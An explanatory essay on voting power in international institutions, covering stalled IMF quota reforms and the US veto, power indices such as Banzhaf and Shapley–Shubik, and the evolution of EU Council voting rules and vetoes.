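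The quota increases needed the consent of members holding only 70% of the quotas, so the United States could not have blocked them alone. But the members had tied the increases to a treaty amendment on the election of the Executive Board, and the amendment needed 85% of the votes. Barack Obama's administration supported the package, but Congress approved it only in December 2015, as part of a budget deal. According to the IMF, the amendment took effect on 26 January 2016, and only then could members pay for their new quotas. Ten days earlier, China had opened the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, partly in response to the slow pace of reform.

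The 15th review ended in 2020 with no increase. The 16th, which finished in December 2023, raised quotas by 50% in proportion to existing ones. According to the Philippine news site Context.ph, the IMF acknowledged that many members would also have supported realigning quota shares. The members instead asked the Executive Board to develop approaches to realignment by June 2025, including a possible new formula.

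Even this increase has stalled. Under the conditions published by the IMF (2025), no member's quota rises until members with 85% of total quotas have consented. The United States has 17.42%, so every other member's increase must wait for Congress. The condition is meant to protect the US veto. If everyone else's quota had risen by half while Congress was still debating, the US voting share would have dropped to about 11.7% and the United States would have lost its veto.

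The Board first extended the deadline for consent in November 2024, as the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025) records. Further extensions moved it to 15 November 2026.

Neither cost nor lost votes easily explains the delay. The increase would mostly move US money from the New Arrangements to Borrow, a backup fund to which some members lend voluntarily, into the US quota, without adding to the budget deficit. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform*, a briefing for supporters of the increase, emphasises that the United States would keep its share and its veto. Both the Biden and Trump administrations asked Congress for approval. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that some Republicans nonetheless saw the deal as favourable to China, because members had promised to reconsider quota shares afterwards. A spending bill passed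 in March had omitted the increase.

Some members of Congress now want concessions in return. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed in June 2026 by the Republican congressman French Hill (2026), would have authorised the SDR 41.5 billion increase in the US quota. It would also have told the US representatives at the Fund to oppose a larger weight for China's currency in the SDR unless China met several conditions on its exchange rate and its treatment of debtors. A separate bill, introduced in April and described in congress.wiki's *Exchange Rate Accountability Act of 2026* (2026), would require the United States to oppose a larger quota for any of the ten biggest shareholders that failed tests on currency policy and reporting. The president could waive this requirement.

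### The 17th review and the US position in late 2026

Members missed the June 2025 target for developing options for realigning quotas. By then they had agreed to start with general principles, which the IMF (2026) published in April 2026 as the *Diriyah Guiding Principles on IMF Quota and Governance Reforms*. The principles will guide the 17th quota review, which is due to finish in 2028 according to Boston University's *The IMF’s 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*.

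The principles say that quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy and that the poorest members' shares need protection. They also say that reform should be "gradual" and "widely acceptable", and that no single review should bring "excessive change" to any member's share. They don't define "excessive change". The members agreed to develop a new formula but did not settle its variables or weights, and they disagree about whether the 2008 formula still meets the standards they set for it.

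The G-24 (2026), which represents developing countries at the Fund, called the principles "an important milestone" and asked for timely progress on the 17th review. In September, BRICS finance ministers and central bank governors said the IMF and the World Bank must change their governance to reflect shifts in the world economy, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (2026).

On 14 October 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration was still working to get the 16th review through Congress. He said any later realignment should reflect members' relative positions in the world economy "and be based on a new quota formula" (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026). Requiring a new formula would rule out the calculation that gives China 13.84% of the votes.

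Perhaps more importantly, Bessent also said that the Fund already had sufficient resources and that future reviews should depend on whether it needed more, according to *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026). If the Fund doesn't need more money, a review on these terms may not increase quotas, which would leave no new quotas to distribute. The United States could therefore support realignment in principle and still keep shares where they are for years.

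### The arguments over the formula

The dispute over GDP is about whether to measure it at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for price differences between countries. If a haircut costs $30 in Switzerland and $3 in Ethiopia, the Swiss one adds ten times as much to GDP at market rates, although the service is the same. Colodenco and colleagues argue that market rates undervalue production in poorer countries and can swing sharply when the real economy has hardly changed. GDP is higher at purchasing power parity than at market rates for 142 of the 190 members they examined.

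Defenders of market rates reply that a quota is a commitment to provide money. The Fund lends currencies that borrowers can use abroad, so a member's ability to contribute depends on what its output is worth on world markets. Purchasing-power figures also rely on price surveys, and the Fund has to extrapolate between surveys.

How unfair the present shares look depends heavily on how output is measured. Emerging and developing countries have 40% of the votes. They produce 60% of world output at purchasing power parity, the figure critics often cite, but a little over 40% at market exchange rates. China is badly under-represented on either measure. The other emerging and developing countries together have about a quarter of world output at market rates and about a third of the votes. A case for giving poorer members more influence therefore has to rest on something other than market GDP, such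 as population, the equality of states or the effect of the Fund's decisions on borrowers.

Openness is harder to defend in its present form. A country that imports parts for $80 and exports the assembled product for $100 adds $20 of value, but the formula counts $180 of openness. Another country that makes the whole product at home and exports it for $100 adds five times as much value but gets only $100 of openness. The formula also counts trade between Germany and France but not trade between California and Texas. Luxembourg, with fewer than a million people, would gain more quota share from strict use of the formula than Indonesia, which has more than 280 million.

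Supporters of openness, many of them in Europe, reply that the Fund exists to keep international payments stable, so countries that depend on those payments have more at stake than GDP alone suggests. This is a good reason to include some measure of exposure, but not to count the same parts twice. Measuring trade by value added would address much of the objection, though the data take longer to compile and cover fewer countries.

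Variability has a similar purpose, because countries whose receipts vary widely are more likely to need a loan. It accounts for about 22% of the formula's total for the Middle East and Central Asia, and 21% for sub-Saharan Africa, well above its weight of 15%. Dropping it would simplify the formula but hurt some of the members that reformers most want to help.

Colodenco and colleagues propose two alternatives meant to raise developing countries' shares while keeping existing vetoes. The first would give GDP a weight of 85%, remove openness and reserves, and lower the compression exponent to 0.903. A 400-fold difference between two countries' totals would then shrink to about 224-fold, compared with 296-fold now. The second would also raise GDP to 85% but keep openness at 15%, because they doubt members would agree to drop it. Putting more weight on GDP helps the United States as well as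 China, since the US economy is very large but trades relatively little for its size. This helps explain how a new formula could increase China's share without ending the US veto.

Japan and some other governments have argued that votes should reflect members' voluntary contributions, such as lending to the Fund outside their quotas and giving money for cheap loans to poor countries. The Diriyah principles mention voluntary contributions and say that a voice in the Fund carries responsibilities, including effective support for it. Critics reply that rich countries could in effect buy votes, and that a country kept to a small quota has less chance to show what it would contribute.

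Matching votes to members' financial commitments to the Fund would also take away the United States' veto. The Congressional Research Service put the country's quota and its lending through the backup fund at 14.5% of the Fund's main lending resources in December 2025, two points below its voting share.

Another defence of present shares does not depend on the formula. The countries that provide most of the usable money bear the risk that borrowers will not repay, and they might provide less if borrowers could outvote them. The bill described by congress.wiki adds the condition that a country should follow the Fund's rules before it gains influence over them. The concern about lending risk is reasonable but applies poorly to China, which is a large creditor. The concern about rules applies better, but the IMF's treaty already provides penalties for breaking them. The Fund can suspend a member's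 voting rights with 70% of the votes. Using quotas as a penalty instead would let a single member decide who had broken the rules.

### How the lag shows

A voting share that can't change without the leader's consent tends to lag behind changes in power. At the IMF, this lag appears as a gap between countries' calculated and actual shares. Colodenco and colleagues found that the gap is now larger than it was before the 2010 reform narrowed it. Fifteen countries account for 70% of the total gap, and China has by far the largest part.

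Members have also agreed more easily to increase the Fund's resources than to redistribute votes. The 16th review asked every member to commit 50 percent more and gave none a larger share. Paulo Nogueira Batista, who represented Brazil and other countries on the Executive Board, blamed a circular rule in which "veto power is used to protect veto power."

The US veto is only one obstacle to strict realignment with the formula. European members could also block it, and the euro area and the United Kingdom together would lose more quota share than the United States. Because 70 countries would lose quota share, realignment might fail even under a much lower voting threshold. The 2010 reform passed because the negotiators departed from the formula and found a distribution that enough members could accept. The US veto delayed that reform by five years after almost everyone had agreed to it.

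The United States' share has fallen by more than eleven percentage points since Bretton Woods, and China's rose by over half in 2016. But every change since the 1970s has left the United States above 15%, so none has tested whether it would accept a reduction that ended its veto.

Delay also benefits the institution, because a leader that is sure of its veto has less reason to leave. The veto may have helped keep the United States in the IMF while it withdrew from other organizations in 2025 and 2026, so removing the veto would at least be a risk.

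A designer who wanted votes to follow power more closely could make shares move part of the way towards the formula automatically every five years, unless the members voted to stop them. This would be difficult at the IMF because a larger quota is also a larger financial commitment, and legislatures are reluctant to authorise sums that a formula will determine later. Colodenco and colleagues suggest considering whether to separate the quota's different roles, which would allow votes to change without new payments. The United States would still have to agree to adopt automatic adjustment, knowing that on present figures it would eventually lose its veto.

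## Setting the threshold and measuring real voting power

The dispute over IMF quotas is about how many votes each member should have, but how much power those votes give also depends on the threshold for passing a decision. Suppose member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1.

| Threshold | Winning coalition | Votes | Members it cannot lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | A and B | 99 | A and B |
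| 51 | A and C | 51 | A and C |
| 51 | A, B and C | 100 | A |
| 67 | A and B | 99 | A and B |
| 67 | A, B and C | 100 | A and B |

At a threshold of 51, B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because A needs one partner and either will do. At 67, A and C together fall short, so A needs B, and C's vote can never change the result. Luxembourg was in C's position in the European Community's early Council.

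### Counting the votes that matter

The *Banzhaf index*, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, turns this kind of table into a number. A member is critical to a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without it. If ηᵢ is the number of coalitions to which member i is critical, its share of voting power is:

**βᵢ = ηᵢ ÷ (the sum of η for all members)**

With a threshold of 51, A is critical three times and B and C once each, so their shares of voting power are 60%, 20% and 20%. With a threshold of 67, A and B are critical twice each and C never is, so the shares become 50%, 50% and 0%.

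Another version of the index divides ηᵢ by 2ⁿ⁻¹, the number of ways the other n − 1 members can vote. The result is the chance that member i decides the outcome if each of the others votes by tossing a coin. At a threshold of 51, that chance is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for each other member.

The *Shapley–Shubik index* starts from a different picture, in which members join a coalition one at a time. The member whose arrival takes the coalition to the threshold is pivotal, and the index is the share of all possible orders in which a given member is pivotal:

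**φᵢ = the sum of s!(n − s − 1)! ÷ n!**

The sum covers every group of s other members that loses without i and wins with it. Three members can join in six orders. At a threshold of 51, A is pivotal in four of them and B and C in one each, so A has 67% of the power by this index, compared with 60% by the other. At a threshold of 67, the two indices agree.

The IMF's 191 members can form more than 3 × 10⁵⁷ coalitions, too many to list by hand, but computers can count them without listing them. In *Computing the Power Distribution in the IMF* (2016), Kurz calculated exact values of both indices for the Board of Governors, in which every member votes separately.

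### Blocking and passing

A single index hides a difference that matters a great deal to a leader. The sociologist James Coleman proposed separate measures in 1971 for a member's power to block a decision and its power to get one passed. If ω of the 2ⁿ possible coalitions win, then:

- **Power of the whole body to act = ω ÷ 2ⁿ**
- **Member i's power to block = ηᵢ ÷ ω**, the share of winning coalitions that would lose without it
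- **Member i's power to pass = ηᵢ ÷ (2ⁿ − ω)**, the share of losing coalitions that would win if it joined

For A, B and C, the results are:

| | Threshold of 51 | Threshold of 67 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power of the body to act | 38% | 25% |
| A's power to block | 100% | 100% |
| A's power to pass | 60% | 33% |
| B's power to block | 33% | 100% |
| B's power to pass | 20% | 33% |

C has as much power as B to block or pass measures when the threshold is 51, but none when it is 67. A already has a veto at 51, so raising the threshold to 67 doesn't increase its power to block. The higher threshold makes it harder for A to get anything passed and gives B a veto too.

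The Americans wanted the IMF to require a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which would give them a veto. In 1943 John Maynard Keynes, who led the British side in the negotiations and preferred simple majorities, replied that the rule would also let small groups obstruct the United States. Gold-producing countries, for example, might stop it from changing the gold value of the dollar.

Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, tested Keynes's argument using the 1999 distribution of votes, in which the United States had 17.55%.

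| Threshold | Coalitions that win | US power to block | US power to pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 76% | 76% |
| 60% | 22% | 98% | 28% |
| 70% | 3.2% | 99.99% | 3.3% |
| 85% | 0.001% | 100% | 0.001% |

Japan held 6.3% of the votes. Its power to block decisions was 17% at a 50% threshold and 99.8% at an 85% threshold. At 85%, its power to pass decisions was almost the same as the United States'. Leech concluded that the 85% rule works against American interests and that the United States should support simple majorities for all decisions.

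A leader may still have good reasons to care more about blocking. It can often do alone what an institution refuses to do, such as lend directly to a country in crisis. Reversing a decision it opposed is much harder, particularly once the institution has sold its gold or amended its treaty. The informal influence Stone described also helps a leader more in getting proposals considered than in stopping one that everybody else wants. And a state whose consent is essential can ask for changes in return, so the power to block also gives it some influence over what passes.

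These reasons are weaker when the leader needs the institution to act quickly, as with IMF loans, but those already need only a simple majority. Leech's advice would improve the United States' odds on the decisions that now need 85%, but the United States would also lose some of them outright.

### Choosing a threshold to fit the votes

Voting shares are hard to renegotiate, so a designer could adjust the threshold instead. In *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, Petróczy (2026) calculated the Banzhaf index of every member of the IMF's Board of Governors at thresholds from 50% to 87%, to find the threshold at which members' shares of power come closest to their shares of votes.

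Petróczy measured the gap by adding up the differences for all members, and by adding up their squares, which gives more weight to large differences. Both sums change little when a small member loses half its power, so Petróczy also looked for the largest proportional gap for any single member.

The sum of differences was smallest at 59%, and the other two measures were smallest at 58%. At 58%, the United States has 16.93% of the power, close to its voting share, and no member's power differs from its voting share by more than about 3%. The results at the thresholds the IMF actually uses are much further apart:

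| | United States | Japan | China | Ethiopia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting share | 16.49% | 6.14% | 6.08% | 0.09% |
| Share of power at 50% | 23.26% | 5.54% | 5.49% | 0.08% |
| Share of power at 85% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 2.90% | 0.15% |

The United States' figure is high at a 50% threshold because the other members' votes tend to cancel out. Together they hold 83.51% of the votes. If each decides by coin toss, their yes votes average about 41.8%. The United States decides the result whenever their yes votes total between 33.51% and 50%. The average is in the middle of that range, so this happens about three-quarters of the time.

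With an 85% threshold, the American vote can matter only if other members with at least 68.51% of the votes are in favour. If coin tosses decide how members vote, support almost never gets that high. When it does, the coalition usually has so few votes to spare that losing Japan or China would also defeat the proposal.

A designer can estimate the threshold without the full calculation by using an approximation Ruff proposed in 2009. It sets the threshold at ½(1 + √Σw²), where w is each member's voting share as a fraction of 1. The threshold rises as votes become more concentrated. For the IMF, the formula gives 60.9%.

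A threshold of 58% also has drawbacks. Only 26% of possible coalitions would win, about half as many as under a simple majority. The United States would still be hard to outvote, since on Leech's figures its power to block was already 92% at a 55% threshold. The method also treats the existing voting shares as the right ones, so it would reproduce the gap between China's quota and the IMF's formula.

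The 2.90% figure is a share of all the occasions on which any member is critical. At a threshold of 85%, nearly every large member is critical to nearly every winning coalition, so the shares even out, even though the United States has a veto that Japan and China lack. Leech got a similarly odd result after asking what voting share would give the United States 17.55% of the power and adjusting all the members' votes step by step until the index matched the target. The required share was 14% at a threshold of 50% and almost 70% at a threshold of 85%. Few people would conclude from the second result that the United States needs four times as many votes, since it already has a secure veto.

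### Raising the threshold to keep a veto

Mountford (2008), in *The Historical Development of IMF Governance*, traces the 85% threshold to European governments rather than the United States. During negotiations to create SDRs in the late 1960s, these governments insisted that any decision to issue SDRs require an 85% majority, so that the European Community's members could block one together. The First Amendment to the IMF's treaty introduced the rule in 1969.

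The United States gained from the higher figure a few years later. In the quota review that ended in March 1976, oil exporters were to double their share and the industrial countries had to give up votes. Gold (1976) explains in *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* that the United States accepted a fall in its voting share from 20.75% to 19.96% on the understanding that every 80% threshold, including the one for amending the treaty, would rise to 85%. The other members would together hold 80.04% of the votes, enough to meet an 80% threshold without the United States. Gold, then the IMF's general counsel, added that new members might reduce the American share further.

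The Second Amendment raised the threshold when it took effect in 1978. Leech dates the increase to 1969, but Gold was writing while members were still considering the amendment. Adopting it required 80% of the vote under the old rule, so the United States could still have blocked it. The United States negotiated the higher threshold before its share fell too low to insist on one.

Other members also used the opportunity. According to Mountford, the Second Amendment added about 39 types of decision to the 18 that already required special majorities. Developing countries asked for an 85% threshold for setting up a council of ministers with power over the Fund, which gave them a joint veto over its creation. An attempt to set up the council in 2000 failed for lack of support.

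The change in votes had strange effects on smaller members. According to Petróczy's summary of Dreyer and Schotter's *Power Relationships in the International Monetary Fund* (1980), the voting shares of 38 countries fell but their Banzhaf indices rose. Dreyer and Schotter argued that in many cases the negotiators might have achieved the opposite of what they intended.

The World Bank did the same a decade later. The United States had 35% of the Bank's votes in 1947, but by the late 1980s its share was about to fall below 20%, and Japan was about to become the second-largest shareholder. In June 1987 the Bank's governors resolved to replace "four-fifths" with "eighty-five percent" in the rule on amendments, as the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1987) records, and the change took effect in February 1989. Lichtenstein (2018), in *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in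 Comparative Context*, links the change to the agreement to reduce the American share. The United States now has about 16% of the votes and is the only member above 15%, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

Keeping the veto this way also made it easier for other members to block decisions. In 1994 developing countries blocked a proposal from the industrial countries to issue SDRs only to newer members that had never received any. In 1997 the governors approved a compromise that gave SDRs to every member, but it needed a treaty amendment, which the United States did not accept for more than a decade. The amendment took effect only in 2009.

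Raising the threshold again would have greater drawbacks. If the American share of IMF votes fell below 15%, a threshold of 90% would preserve the US veto, but on present shares it would also allow Japan and China together to block a decision. At 95%, China could do so alone.

### Are all coalitions equally likely?

Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis, political scientists who study the EU, objected that power indices leave out what members want and so explain nothing about how they behave. The Banzhaf index gives a coalition of the United States and Iran the same weight as one of the United States and Britain. It also assumes that members decide independently, although many vote in groups.

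Changing that last assumption can reverse the result. If the euro area and the United Kingdom, with about 25.6% of the IMF's votes, always voted together and every other member voted yes or no at random with equal probability, the United States' chance of deciding a simple-majority vote would fall from about three-quarters to about one-fifth, and the European bloc's chance would be about four-fifths.

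The choice of index can matter just as much. Petróczy gives the example of a member with 20% of the votes and 200 others that share the rest equally. At a threshold of 50%, the large member has 98% of the power on the Banzhaf index but 25% on the Shapley–Shubik index. The Banzhaf index in effect treats votes as independent coin tosses, so those of the 200 small members nearly cancel out and leave the large member to decide. The Shapley–Shubik index in effect assumes that proposals vary in popularity, with every level from none to universal equally likely. The large member then decides only when between 37.5% and 62.5% of the others are in favour.

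The same reasoning gives a rough Shapley–Shubik figure for the United States at the IMF if the other members are treated as many small voters. The figure is about 20% at a threshold of 50% and 18% at 85%. The Banzhaf index falls from 23% to 3% between the same thresholds, so much of the case that the 85% rule harms the United States depends on using that index.

Leech prefers the Banzhaf index, partly because it agreed better with independent evidence about who controls companies with one large shareholder. However, the index treats votes as independent coin tosses, which are a poor guide to decisions that need 85%. Governments usually negotiate such proposals until nearly everyone supports them and the only question left is whether one large member will hold out. This happened with the 2010 quota reform, which would be extremely unlikely if votes were coin tosses.

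Leech replies to Garrett and Tsebelis that power indices are tools for designing institutions and were never meant to predict votes. A voting rule may last for decades, while alliances change. The Soviet Union, for example, never took up the large quota that the IMF's designers had planned for it. A rule fitted to the alliances of 1944 would have suited hardly anyone by 1950, which is a good reason to use a measure that leaves alliances out.

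This is a reasonable defence of the indices for comparing rules, and they are good at identifying a member like C whose votes cannot change the outcome. It is less persuasive for a leader that already knows who its rivals are. A designer can at least repeat the calculation with likely blocs. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (2025) does this for the IMF's Executive Board, treating countries that share a director as groups formed in advance. Including political preferences is riskier, because the results then depend on how the modeller estimates them. Petróczy cites work by Aleskerov and colleagues in which the group of countries led by the Netherlands had more power than the United States at high thresholds.

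A de facto veto does not depend on these assumptions, because it holds even when all other members are united. The last column of this table gives the smallest number of IMF members, excluding the United States, that could together block a decision on current shares if all members voted.

| Threshold | Voting share that gives a de facto veto | Fewest other IMF members able to block |
| --- | --- | --- |
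| More than 50% | 50% or more | About 17 |
| Two-thirds | More than 33.3% | 8 |
| 70% | More than 30% | 7 |
| 75% | More than 25% | 5 |
| 80% | More than 20% | 4 |
| 85% | More than 15% | 3 |
| 90% | More than 10% | 2 |

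## Protecting small members without paralysing large ones: the EU Council

In 1958 the six founders of the European Economic Community, the EU's forerunner, gave France, West Germany and Italy four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the other members in favour had exactly 11 votes, which was impossible because each of them had an even number. Luxembourg therefore had no voting power, despite holding 5.9% of the votes. A threshold of 11 or 13 would have given it as much power as Belgium on the Banzhaf index.

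*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) points out that this rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the executive body that drafts most EU laws. Other decisions by weighted vote also needed the support of four states, so the three large members, with 12 votes between them, still needed a fourth state, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg's vote was decisive in only that coalition, which gave it about 2% of the voting power.

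Luxembourg had several reasons to join anyway. Many decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965, according to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European integration. Where the weighted vote applied, ministers could amend the Commission's proposal only unanimously, so the large states could not rewrite it over Luxembourg's objection. Luxembourg also had a long-standing economic partnership with Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had cast their five votes together for whichever position two of them supported, Luxembourg would have had 10% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index. Luxembourg also paid only 0.2% of the budget, according to *Brexit* (Petróczy, Rogers and Kóczy, 2018).

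The first enlargement, in 1973, ended the anomaly. Luxembourg now had 2 of 58 votes, and the threshold was 41. The other five founders together had 40, so Luxembourg's vote could decide an outcome for the first time, although its share of the votes had fallen to 3.4%.

### Two compromises outside the treaty

The founding treaty provided for wider majority voting from January 1966. France feared for the common agricultural policy and boycotted the Council from 30 June 1965 to 30 January 1966. Luxembourg's prime minister, Pierre Werner, chaired the talks that ended the boycott. The six members agreed that when a majority decision affected a member's very important interests, they would try to find a solution acceptable to everyone. France insisted that talks must then continue until all agreed, but the others did not accept this, and the *Luxembourg compromise* recorded the disagreement without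 resolving it.

In practice, the Luxembourg compromise of 1966 gave every government an informal veto, and for most of the next two decades ministers rarely voted. The veto worked only as long as other governments tolerated it, which they did partly because they might want to use it themselves. In 1982 Britain invoked the compromise to hold up farm prices while it argued about its budget contribution, and the majority outvoted it. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, extended majority voting to most of the laws needed for a single market.

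The next dispute was over how many votes should be enough to block a decision. In 1994 the EU had twelve members, and the blocking minority was 23 votes. The accession of Austria, Finland and Sweden would raise the total to 87 votes and the blocking minority to 26. Britain and Spain wanted to keep it at 23. Under the *Ioannina compromise*, named after the Greek city where foreign ministers met, opponents with 23 to 25 votes could not block a decision, but the Council had to do all in its power, within a reasonable time, to find a solution that at least 65 votes would support. This gave Britain and Spain a way to delay decisions while preserving the other members' right to vote eventually.

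### What large and small states traded

Governments renegotiated the weights at Nice in December 2000 to prepare for new members, ten of which joined in 2004. Germany, France, Britain and Italy received 29 votes each, Spain and Poland 27 each, Luxembourg 4 and Malta 3. Once there were 27 members, the votes totalled 345, and a decision needed 255 of them and the support of a majority of states. Any member could also ask for a check that the supporting states represented at least 62% of the EU's population.

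Each provision benefited some of the member states. France kept the same number of votes as Germany, which had about 20 million more people, and Germany got the population check in return. The large states gave up their second Commission seats and received heavier weights. Spain and Poland did best, each with 93% of Germany's votes and about half its population. Small states remained far over-represented. A Maltese citizen's vote carried about 20 times as much weight as a German's, according to *New Council voting means Germany not just Europe's reluctant paymaster*, an article by the campaign group Transport & Environment.

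The Nice rules also made proposals hard to pass. In 1958, 14 of the 64 possible coalitions of member states (22%) had enough votes to pass one. Under Nice, with 27 members, about 2% did.

The Treaty of Lisbon, signed in 2007, replaced negotiated weights with the present double majority of 55% of states (15 of today's 27) and 65% of population. About 13% of possible coalitions meet both thresholds. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72%.

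Large states gained a count based on population, which adjusts without renegotiation as populations change. Small states benefit from the other count, which gives each member one vote, so Malta equals Germany. The thirteen smallest members can therefore block a law together, although they have less than 10% of the EU's population. Blocking on population requires at least four states, which stops Germany, France and Italy from blocking alone with their share of about 47%. This protection is weaker than it looks, because the fourth state can be any member, however small.

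### The square root and Poland's fight

Poland's alternative had a respectable theory behind it. In 1946 Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, asked how many votes each country should have for every citizen to have the same influence on an international body. If citizens vote by tossing coins, the chance that one person decides the national result in a country with N voters is about √(2 ÷ πN).

| | Small country | Large country |
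| --- | --- | --- |
| Voters | 1 million | 64 million |
| Chance that one voter decides the national result | 1 in 1,250 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Voting power the country needs for equal influence per citizen | 1 | 8 |

If one country has 64 times as many voters as another, each of its voters is only one-eighth as likely to decide a national vote. Giving the larger country 8 times the voting power in the Council would make citizens of both countries equally influential. Giving it 64 times the voting power would make each of its citizens 8 times as influential as a citizen of the smaller country. A country's voting power should therefore be proportional to the square root of its population, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) explains.

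Wojciech Słomczyński and Karol Życzkowski of the Jagiellonian University in Kraków turned this into a complete voting rule in 2004, known as the *Jagiellonian compromise*. Each state's votes equal the square root of its population, and a single threshold of about 62% makes each state's voting power nearly match its share of the votes. About 50 scientists supported the rule in an open letter to governments. According to *Invariably Suboptimal* (2008), about 16% of possible coalitions would win under this rule, slightly more than under the Lisbon Treaty's.

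The next table compares approximate Banzhaf shares for the 27 members of 2007.

| | Population | Power under Nice | Power under Lisbon | Power under the square-root rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 16.6% | 7.8% | 12% | 9.4% |
| Poland | 7.7% | 7.4% | 6% | 6.4% |
| Belgium | 2.1% | 3.7% | 3% | 3.4% |
| Luxembourg | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% | 0.7% |

The Lisbon Treaty moved voting power from middle-sized states to the largest and smallest ones. Its requirement that a minimum number of states agree gave Luxembourg more voting power than it had under the Nice Treaty. *Size does matter* (2014), a briefing by the consultancy FleishmanHillard, warned that smaller states would lose, which was true of their share of the weights.

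The table also helps explain why Poland found so few allies. The square-root rule would have given Poland only slightly more power than the Lisbon rule, but it would have cut Germany's power by about a fifth and Luxembourg's by more than half. The Czech Republic, which has about as many people as Belgium, was Poland's main supporter.

Like the Banzhaf index, the theory also assumes that citizens vote independently, as if each tossed a coin. If a popular leader or a recession moves many citizens in the same direction, a citizen's chance of casting the deciding vote falls roughly in proportion to population rather than its square root, and the argument then supports weights proportional to population.

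During the June 2007 summit, Poland's president, Lech Kaczyński, and his brother Jarosław, the prime minister, threatened to block the new treaty because of its voting rule. Jarosław argued that Poland would have had 66 million people without the Second World War. The German chancellor, Angela Merkel, proposed opening the treaty negotiations without Poland, but her threat was limited because the treaty still needed Poland's ratification.

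Poland dropped its proposal to base voting weights on the square root of population in return for a delay to the new voting rules. The Nice weights stayed in force until 31 October 2014, almost five years after the rest of the Lisbon Treaty took effect. From then until 31 March 2017, any member could ask for a vote under the old weights. Poland also secured a new version of the Ioannina compromise, which has no end date. Since April 2017, it has allowed states to require further talks if they make up 55% of a blocking minority, which means about 19% of the EU's population or eight states.

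The delay secured Poland's signature without changing the rule the other members wanted. The politicians who had to defend the loss of the old weights at home would probably be out of office when it took effect. The weights lapsed automatically, so Poland would have needed every member's agreement to keep them. By then they had also become less useful to Poland. On 9 March 2017, three weeks before the deadline, it opposed a second term for Donald Tusk as president of the European Council, where national leaders meet, and lost by 27 to 1, a result that no system of weights could have changed.

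### After Britain left

Britain's departure in 2020 raised every remaining state's share of both the EU's population and its member count. Yet the eight smallest states lost voting power on the Banzhaf index, while Poland's rose by more than 28%, as *Double Majority and Generalized Brexit* (2018) had calculated.

Rounding explains much of this, because the 55% threshold meant 16 states when there were 28 members and means 15 now that there are 27. The lower requirement was easier to meet, so coalitions less often needed a small state's vote to reach it. Petróczy and colleagues found that if Britain had left before Croatia joined in 2013, the requirement would have stayed at 15 and small states would have gained power instead. The next accession will raise the requirement to 16 again, which should favour small states.

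These shifts would matter more if ministers voted as assumed in the indices. Since 2004, ministers have passed roughly two-thirds to four-fifths of the laws that needed only a majority without any government opposing or abstaining. The share depends on the period and on how abstentions are counted. Britain was on the losing side in 2.6% of recorded votes from 2004 to 2009 and in 12.3% from 2009 to 2015. No other member was on the losing side in much more than 5% of votes in the second period.

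Unanimity is weak evidence of agreement here too, since a government about to lose often trades its vote for a small change in the text. The voting rule still influences what that government can get. Warntjen, cited by Petróczy and colleagues, found that a member's request to change a law was more likely to succeed when states with more votes backed it.

### The dispute over unanimity

Foreign policy, tax, the long-term budget and the admission of new members still mostly require unanimity. Hungary repeatedly used its veto under Viktor Orbán, who was prime minister until his defeat in April 2026. In December 2023 he blocked €50 billion in aid to Ukraine, then accepted it seven weeks later.

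The other members learned to bypass Hungary's veto. The EU had frozen about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets, and keeping them frozen required a unanimous vote every six months. In December 2025 the Council used a treaty article on economic emergencies, which needs only a qualified majority (the EU's term for the double majority), to freeze them indefinitely. Hungary and Slovakia voted against the move.

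A week later, leaders considered lending the money to Ukraine. Most of the assets were in Belgium, which feared that Russia would sue and leave it to pay. The leaders dropped the plan and agreed to borrow €90 billion instead. They used "enhanced cooperation", which lets a group of members proceed without the rest, as Agence Europe's *Maroš Šefčovič advocates acting without changing European treaties* noted. Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic did not have to share the cost. Belgium's objection carried more weight than its 2.6% share of the EU population would suggest, because Belgium would have borne most of the risk.

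In September 2026, eleven governments, including those of France, Germany, Spain and the Netherlands, asked the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, to explore wider use of majority voting in foreign policy. They also wanted governments to stop linking foreign policy decisions to unrelated disputes, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes*. They also suggested "constructive abstention", under which a state that abstains need not apply a decision but accepts that it commits the EU. The eleven have about 63% of the EU's population, so they would narrowly miss the population threshold for a qualified majority and fall four short of the required number of states.

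Of the ten smallest members, only Luxembourg signed. This may be partly because small states would lose more blocking power than large ones. Malta and Germany can each block any decision under unanimity, but under the double majority Malta's power to block, by Coleman's measure, would fall to about 10% and Germany's to about 80%. Small states also have particular interests to protect. Ireland, Malta and Cyprus have long defended the veto on tax, which matters a great deal to their economies.

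Other objections to ending the veto do not depend on a country's size. EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* argues that abstaining is no substitute for a government's right to refuse a position it considers contrary to a vital interest. Jan Muś, in EUalive's *CFSP*, calls the veto a symptom of deeper differences between members, which would remain if the voting rule changed. The European Commission (2026), however, said in a reply to the European Parliament that a larger EU would face a higher risk of one or a few states blocking decisions.

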